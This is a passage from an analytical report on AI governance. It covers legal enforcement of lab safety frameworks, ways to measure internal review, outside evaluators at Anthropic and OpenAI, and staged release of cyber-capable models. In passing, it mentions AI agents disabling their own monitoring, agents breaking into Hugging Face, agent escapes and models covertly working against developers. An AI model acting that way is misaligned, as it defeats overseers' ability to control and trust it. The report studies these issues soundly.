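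The lab does not need state approval to release Heron. Under SB 53, California could seek up to $1 million because the lab broke its own framework. If the release report claimed that the lab met its 99% standard, that would be a false statement and could cost the lab up to another $1 million. New York could bring a similar case. The full $2 million in California penalties would be 0.01% of the lab's revenue and would not take Heron off the market.

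The European Commission could fine the lab up to $600 million if it found that the lab had intentionally or negligently failed to reduce a systemic risk. It could also require a better filter or, if the lab had not published the weights, have Heron effectively withdrawn in Europe.

California could also sue under consumer-protection law if the lab had advertised the 99% standard to customers, and a court might order the lab to correct the claim or stop the practice. Shareholders would have a case only if they had lost money and the standard had mattered to the value of their shares. A customer whose contract guaranteed the standard could sue for breach.

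Now suppose the lab had changed 99% to 80% the day before release. SB 53 allows this. The lab must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public might spend most of a month reading a version the lab no longer followed. The lab could not truthfully say during that time that it complied with the old version. But California would have no obvious claim that the lab had broken its framework, and the result would probably be the same under New York's law.

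The rewrite would constrain the Commission much less, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act. If 80% was inadequate before the rewrite, it would still be inadequate afterward. The lab also could not change a customer's contract on its own, or undo last year's misleading advertisement by editing its website.

#### A real dispute over wording

The closest real case is less clear-cut. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model apparently without the safeguards its framework required against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research.

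OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had concluded that the model lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive test for it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was unambiguous.

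The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty has become public. A court might accept OpenAI's reading. But if a company can explain what its framework means on the day it releases a model, it may in effect be able to change the framework without having to justify the change. A regulator could prevent this by asking companies to settle ambiguities before testing begins, when they don't yet know which reading will suit them.

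### Do legal duties make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. Under SB 53, a lab that promises 99% filtering and achieves 95% faces more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" filtering and achieves 50%. Reporting problems candidly carries a similar risk, as lawyers at other labs will have noticed. Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's own reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

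Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits this worry, but Anthropic cited competition from less careful rivals, a reason that would have applied without the law. The maximum fine of $1 million also seems too small to explain the change. The prospect of a public lawsuit and a demand for internal records might matter more than the fine.

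The argument for legal enforcement is that a promise is worth little if there is no penalty for breaking it. Under SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of inconsistency. OpenAI had to defend its reading of a specific sentence. Customers and rival labs have somewhat more reason to believe a framework if an official can punish the company for ignoring it. The law also prevents large developers from avoiding penalties by publishing nothing.

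Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on whether the law sets a minimum. SB 53 makes companies keep promises they write themselves, so it rewards modest promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk, a company gains less from a weak framework because the Commission can still reject its safeguards. To do that, the Commission needs officials with enough expertise to judge a filter and overcome the defense offered by the lab's lawyers. It gained the power to fine companies that breach the duty only in August.

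California could get part of the same benefit with a smaller change. It could require developers to publish any weaker threshold, and their reasons for it, at least 30 days before releasing a model that depends on it. Developers could still revise their thresholds as the science improved, but they would have to defend the change while others could still object to the release.

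## How can one tell whether company review changes what a company does?

A law can make a company follow its own safety framework, but the company's reviewers still make most of the judgments the framework calls for. It is hard to tell from the figures companies publish whether those judgments change anything. Microsoft, for example, reports more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, workshops on threats to AI agents attended by more than 3,000 engineers, and over 11,000 submissions processed by its security centre, besides its 450 or so sensitive-use cases.

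Like the case count, these figures measure review activity, regardless of what the reviewers decided. A count can rise because the company launched more products or widened its criteria for review. It also leaves out anything that never reached the reviewers, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

Three other measures would reveal more:

- **The share of cases that reviewers refused, changed or delayed.** This requires a record of what the team first proposed. Otherwise, a safeguard that the team had always planned looks like the reviewers' achievement.
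- **The severity of faults found before and after release.** If reviewers find 40 serious faults before launch and users find 10 more afterwards, review caught 80% of the known ones. Counting only serious faults matters, because reviewers could otherwise improve their score by finding trivial ones.
- **Decisions later reversed.** If a company often withdraws products its reviewers approved, the reviewers are probably too lenient. If executives often overturn refusals, the reviewers lack power.

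The share of refusals is the easiest of these to publish and probably the easiest to misread.

### Equal refusal rates, different effects

At each of two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, staff think of 240 products a year, 60 of them dangerous. Alder's reviewers have been strict for years, so its staff drop 40 of the dangerous ideas before submitting anything. Birch's staff submit everything. Both sets of reviewers refuse 5% of what they see, and every product they refuse is dangerous.

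| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ideas | 60 | 60 |
| Dropped before review | 40 | 0 |
| Proposals reviewed | 200 | 240 |
| Proposals refused | 10 (5%) | 12 (5%) |
| Dangerous products released | 10 | 48 |

If both companies would have released everything without review, Alder's review stopped 50 dangerous products and Birch's stopped 12. Yet their refusal rates are the same, and Birch could report more refusals.

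Alder's figures might instead mean that its staff learned to describe dangerous products as harmless, or to launch them without telling the reviewers. An outsider could check by comparing the list of launches with the list of review cases, and by reading early planning documents to see what happened to the 40 missing ideas. Those documents might also show that staff dropped some useful, harmless products for fear of a refusal, a drawback of strict review that refusal rates don't measure.

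### What happened in the chemical industry

Few researchers have been able to make such comparisons inside AI companies. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos write that research on development teams is scarce partly because companies protect their internal processes. Other industries have regulated themselves for longer, and the data on the American chemical industry are unusually good.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their toxic releases. They weighted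 the chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and used chemical companies that had not joined as the comparison group.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling across the industry, so comparing only members' emissions before and after they joined could have made the program look successful.

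This doesn't prove that joining made companies dirtier. Members already tended to pollute more than their peers before joining, and some may have joined to protect their reputations while changing little. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's good name without meeting its requirements.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the programme over a longer period, with a method meant to account for which companies chose to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion paper on accidents, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an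 explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A researcher who measured only one of these outcomes would have misjudged the programme as a whole.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when such promises lead to real changes. They looked at American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

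These two findings about regulators are compatible, because frequent inspection makes neglect easier to discover, while a company that promises to reform under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. For AI, they suggest that internal review will change a lab's behavior more where officials regularly examine its work, and that we should expect less from promises a lab makes during a dispute with the government.

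Studies of AI companies also need a comparison group and need to account for which companies volunteer, but the measurements are harder to transfer. Chemical plants emit measurable amounts of known substances every year, and the law required members and non-members to report them in the same way. AI companies have no equivalent inventory of harm. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, and nearly all have some form of internal review, so researchers have no large group of similar labs without it to compare them with. A low rate of ordinary accidents would also provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

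### Letting outsiders check the judgment

With so few labs to compare, another approach is to give outsiders the evidence a lab's own reviewers used and see whether they reach the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been the outside reviewer at Anthropic several times.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

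If METR had checked only Anthropic's conclusion, it would have agreed and missed the weak reasoning, which might have led to a wrong answer about the next model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review probably improved that report. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, and the review gave it no reason to withdraw the model.

#### The August report

METR gained much more access that summer. From August 12 to October 29, its staff worked at Anthropic, with a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They also saw internal measurements of Anthropic's training runs and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

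If AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, that could meet the automated-research threshold in the company's policy. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

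METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The August report had therefore understated the acceleration mainly by presenting a close judgment about the threshold as clear.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of two falls near the middle of all these ranges. When the evidence is this uncertain, a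 company's reviewers can honestly defend either conclusion about whether the threshold was crossed, so it matters a good deal who decides and whether they gain from the decision.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic might have said the same without it. Its chief executive had already called in September for the industry to slow down. METR's clearest contribution was to let the public learn that the private report had been less confident than the published one.

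#### Who decides what the public reads?

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still had to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes METR.

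A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give it the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish a lab's research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold them from legislators, since a committee could agree to read them in private.

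An earlier review, which covered what the August report said about misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), had even stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it requested no redactions. The three METR researchers worked from the internal report alone.

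Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced better terms for METR's future work. Six METR staff now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, including company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. It is too early to know how much more the public will see, because a broad reading of "model architecture" could still let Anthropic redact much of the evidence on why research is speeding up.

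Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the labs. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

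The objection about authority is right, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't delay a model. The objection about independence is harder to assess. METR has published two sets of findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, so its ties have not kept it silent, but nobody knows what a more distant evaluator would have written. An evaluator that needs to be invited back also has a reason to be gentle, even if it takes no money.

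#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. The nonprofit Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

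The four have different tasks. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work.

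The restrictions differ too:

| Assessment | What the evaluators see | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal metrics and interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Information in categories set in advance |
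| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information; staff interviews that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

Under Apollo's rule on interviews, if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it could also keep out the most damaging testimony, which is often the hardest to prove from documents.

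Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Company review matters most for these models, because no customer or rival can test them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while only a company's staff use a model, and that testing the finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

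OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will, however, receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Since the committee otherwise depends on OpenAI's own people for information, an outside report could help it make better use of its power to halt a release. If the committee then delayed a model because of something Transluce found, that would be good evidence that outside review had changed OpenAI's conduct, though the public might never hear about it.

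A more basic problem with outside safety audits is that they lack the agreed standards accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A disagreement between METR and a lab's reviewers therefore shows which judgments depend on who makes them, but doesn't by itself show who is wrong.

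### A study that could be done

Researchers could learn much more about ordinary product reviews than about frontier releases, because there are thousands of such reviews and only a few frontier releases each year. The auditors that signers of the White House accord have agreed to hire could study these reviews on company premises and publish only the totals.

Each company would keep a log of its cases in a common format. Before review, the product team would record what it planned to launch, when and with which safeguards. The reviewers would add their decision, any conditions and the name of anyone who overruled them. Withdrawn proposals would stay in the log, which would help to distinguish Alder from Birch. The form for each case should be short, because people who see it as a formality will fill it in badly.

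Outsiders would then review a random sample again, without seeing the original decisions. Suppose they review 100 products that a company approved and would have refused six of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share of approvals they would have refused is roughly 2% to 13%, which is wide but much more informative than a count of cases. At one working day per case, this review would take 20 person-weeks, compared with more than 27 for METR's work on Anthropic's research speed.

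The second review can also give an estimate of how many faults everyone missed. Suppose the company's reviewers found 30 serious faults in the sampled products, and the outsiders found 20, of which 15 were on both lists. The company's reviewers caught 15 of the outsiders' 20, or 75%. If they caught the same share of all faults, there were about 40:

N ≈ (30 × 20) / 15 = 40

The two groups found 35 different faults between them, so about five remain unknown. This estimate assumes that a fault one group finds is no easier than average for the other to find. But both groups will probably find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so more than five are likely to remain unknown.

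Neither step shows what would have happened without review. To estimate that, researchers need incident records they can match to the log, so they can compare products that had a full review with similar products that had a light one. Companies send their riskiest products for full review, which could make full review look harmful unless the products are closely matched. Companies could solve this for borderline products, where either level of review might be reasonable, by using a lottery to decide which level each product gets.

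Suppose 200 borderline products get a full review and 200 get a light one, and over the next year six of the first group and 12 of the second cause serious incidents. Full review seems to have halved the rate, from 6% to 3%. But with so few incidents, the confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points, so full review may have done nothing. If five companies had the same results, the interval for their pooled data would be about 1 to 5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. To pool their data, the companies need to use the same log and the same definition of an incident.

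A lottery would be reckless for frontier models, and there are too few of them for these statistics. A lab could instead record its launch plan before the safety review begins and have outside evaluators write down their recommendation before hearing the company's. If the lab then changed its plan, the record would show what changed and who asked for it. The lab should also add near misses to this record, including the escapes by AI agents that California's law does not require labs to report.

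## How can one tell whether staged release reduced harm?

When a company releases a model in stages, outsiders can see many of the release dates, even if the company keeps its reviewers' decisions private. They can also test when rivals caught up and count what defenders fixed in the meantime. It is much harder to find out whether the delay reduced harm.

The case for releasing a dangerous model in stages depends on three claims, each of which needs different evidence: limited access gives defenders time, they use it, and less harm follows than if the lab had released the model to everyone at once.

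| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access buys time | Tests of when an equally capable model became available | A rival catches up, or someone gets in without permission |
| Defenders use the time | Repairs that users have installed | Defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them |
| Less harm follows | Actual attacks, compared with an estimate for immediate release | Attackers would not have used the model anyway |

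A count of flaws found establishes none of these, since nobody is safer until someone fixes them.

### The protected window

The protected window is the time from a model's limited release until anyone makes an equally capable model widely available. The lab chooses when the window starts, but any competitor can end it by releasing such a model widely.

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, finds 2,000 flaws in widely used software while only defenders have access to it. They repair 15 a day, and the window lasts 63 days:

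15 × 63 = 945 repairs, or 47% of the flaws

If a rival releases an equally capable model after 20 days, defenders will have repaired only 300, or 15%. Heron's lab might still restrict Heron for all 63 days, so its release dates would be the same with or without the rival's release.

These percentages understate the benefit, because attackers also have less time to exploit the flaws that remain. One way to count this is in flaw-days: one flaw that stays open for one day after attackers get the model. If defenders keep repairing 15 a day until they finish, the totals are roughly:

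| Protected window | Repaired before attackers have the model | Flaw-days of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 133,000 |
| 20 days | 300 (15%) | 96,000 |
| 63 days | 945 (47%) | 37,000 |

The longer window cuts exposure by 72% and the shorter one by 28%. Both figures assume that all flaws are equally dangerous and that every user installs each repair immediately. Defenders would probably fix the worst flaws first, which would help, but many users install updates late.

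The number of repairs depends as much on how fast people make them as on how long the window is. A lab that can't stop a rival from releasing a model after 20 days could still double the repairs made in that time by paying for more people to work on them.

### What delay does in software security

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a flaw secret. The usual compromise is to publish it 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

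The deadline puts pressure on software vendors, who have less reason to hurry if they expect a flaw to stay secret indefinitely. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

Publication also helps attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. A few attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, many more attackers joined in, and the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

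With staged release, a lab tries to inform defenders without informing attackers. But the lab is withholding a tool that can find thousands of flaws, which is different from keeping one flaw secret. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more depends on several things, including whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether an adequate defence exists. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because a vendor can write one patch and send it to everyone, but they warned against assuming the same of AI research.

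Their framework suggests that a delay is most useful when a defence exists but takes time to put in place. That applies much more to a model that finds software flaws, which developers can patch, than to GPT-2, because no patch can stop readers from believing a convincing fake article.

### Why the quiet after GPT-2 proved little

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during GPT-2's staged release. This could be because staging prevented abuse, because propagandists had little use for the model, or because they used it and nobody noticed.

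If ten groups had run propaganda campaigns with GPT-2 and investigators had a 10% chance of spotting each one, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Investigators who found nothing therefore could not rule out ten campaigns, let alone conclude that staged release had prevented any.

Researchers could have learned more by measuring the same thing before and after the full model came out. For example, they could have taken a sample of posts from the same websites every month and estimated how many were machine-written. A jump after November 2019 would have suggested that withholding the model had delayed some abuse. If there had been no jump, the explanation would probably have been that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, or that the researchers' method was too weak to detect the abuse.

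The method might well have been too weak. A detector with a 5% error rate would flag 5.9% of posts if 1% were machine-written and 5% if none were. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only if they knew the error rate very precisely.

### How long did Mythos Preview's window last?

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of staged release because defenders had something to repair. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on April 7, 2026, and released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public 63 days later. The defenders' head start may have been shorter or longer, depending on which rival model counts as equally capable.

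OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

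Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the two models were equally capable at hacking, the window lasted at most 23 days. But OpenAI could filter requests and close accounts, so an attacker with a GPT-5.5 subscription may not have been able to do everything the testers could.

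Open-weight models took longer to catch up, but their developers can't withdraw them once released. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute described this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

The answer also depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK and US government testers, covered a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But when the testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never took full control, while the strongest models took full control for 20 of the 41 on average. By July, then, an open-weight developer's model could give some help with attacking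 a weakly defended network, but much less with turning a flaw into a working attack.

On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model's successor had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulations. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one simulation and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. The simulated networks had no live defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how attacks on a well-defended company would go.

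Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had published the weights in November. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, so on this evidence the open-weight window for Mythos Preview lasted about seven months.

| Event that might have closed the window | Time since April 7 | Could the developer still block misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | At most 23 days | Yes |
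| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 63 days | Yes |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months | No |

An attacker whom safeguards would stop had to wait about seven months, but one who could get around OpenAI's safeguards may have had to wait only a few weeks.

#### The people who got in anyway

Staged release did not delay access for at least one group. Members of a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview on launch day by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They went through an outside contractor's systems. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

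Access by a handful of users does not make a model widely available, so the window, as defined here, stayed open. But intruders who meant harm would have had no reason to tell a journalist, so an estimate of the window has to allow for the possibility that some capable attackers had access during it.

### How much did defenders repair?

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by May 22. In its update, Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total, but it gave the example of Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it suggests that a well-staffed team can use early access quickly.

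Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source software projects, which anyone can use and modify for free and which volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
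|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws grew from roughly 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no new flaws, so a somewhat longer protected window would have made little difference.

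Not all of these repairs resulted from the limited release. The November total covers every Claude model and goes back to November 2025, before Mythos Preview's launch. It also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if users haven't installed it.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts far fewer repairs. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 marked as fixed on November 2. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 202 fixed in early September.

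The true figure is probably above 217. Garrity also traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic's work. A flaw can enter that list before anyone has fixed it, so the CVE count doesn't settle the figure. But the main finding is the same whether the figure is 217 or 629, because even 629 is a small share of what Anthropic reported.

#### Why repairs were slow

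Checking and fixing flaws requires human labor. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already have patches, so it may understate how long patching takes. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most of the 90-day deadlines had not passed.

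Poor reports waste some of the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's dashboard gives a rate of 94.2% for genuine flaws, but this covers only findings that outside security firms had reviewed. Anthropic sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that review. Results from one project can't establish how many of those were wrong, but volunteers had to check them.

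### Did less harm follow?

By November, Garrity knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But as with GPT-2, the number would also be low if staged release had worked, in this case because maintainers would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The count also leaves out flaws nobody has made public.

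Attackers might also have found some of the flaws without Mythos Preview. About 1,650 of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's ledger were marked as duplicates. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. If that explains many of the duplicates, other people could find the same flaws with other tools, and restricting Mythos Preview gave less protection against their exploitation than the length of the window suggests.

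As with product reviews, a lottery could provide a comparison group. Anthropic can't check every project at once, so it could draw lots to decide which of several equally important projects it checks first. Researchers could then see whether attackers exploited fewer flaws in the projects checked first. Nobody would wait longer than the shortage of reviewers already requires. However, known attacks are rare. If attackers normally exploit about 0.45% of flaws, as in Garrity's count, a study would need roughly 10,000 flaws in each group to have a good chance of detecting that early checking had halved the rate.

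Such a lottery would measure the value of giving defenders a head start, but not what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April. The best evidence for that may be what happens now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If attacks on the remaining unpatched flaws rise sharply, lack of access was probably holding some attackers back. Researchers would need to compare attacks on those flaws with attacks on similar flaws in projects that had finished their repairs, because hacking might be increasing for other reasons.

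### What the delay cost

A lab that withholds a model from attackers also withholds it from most defenders. Anthropic reported that in the three weeks after it launched a security tool for business customers in 2026, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The figures don't account for how serious the flaws were, but they suggest that many defenders can fix a lot of flaws with a generally available model.

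Delay is most harmful if attackers already have access. In the Heron example, suppose a public release would double the pace of repair to 30 flaws a day. Staging for 63 days would still be safer if attackers had no equivalent model in that time. But if they had stolen Heron on the first day, staging would produce about 115,000 flaw-days of exposure, compared with 67,000 under immediate release, because it would mainly have slowed down the defenders. A lab that discovers a theft should therefore consider widening defenders' access quickly, even though it may be inclined to restrict the model further.

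Access was also unequal. The launch partners that Anthropic (2026) named included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had about 50 partners for the first eight weeks, then added roughly 150 more. Starting with such companies makes sense because a repair to a major operating system protects everyone who installs it. But a small bank that had written its own payment software did not have JPMorganChase's option of checking it with Mythos Preview.

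As with GPT-2, the restriction also made independent research harder. Most outsiders could not try Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI and Garrity had to rely on announcements, benchmark results and public records. AISI could test the model directly, but a few evaluators chosen by a lab or government can't replace hundreds of researchers looking for different problems.

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check that the company has not rewritten its findings after the fact. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details, before it can safely reveal the details. When it later publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match does not show that the flaw was dangerous, or that an attacker would have needed Mythos Preview to find it.

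## How can one tell whether a forum changed anyone's conduct?

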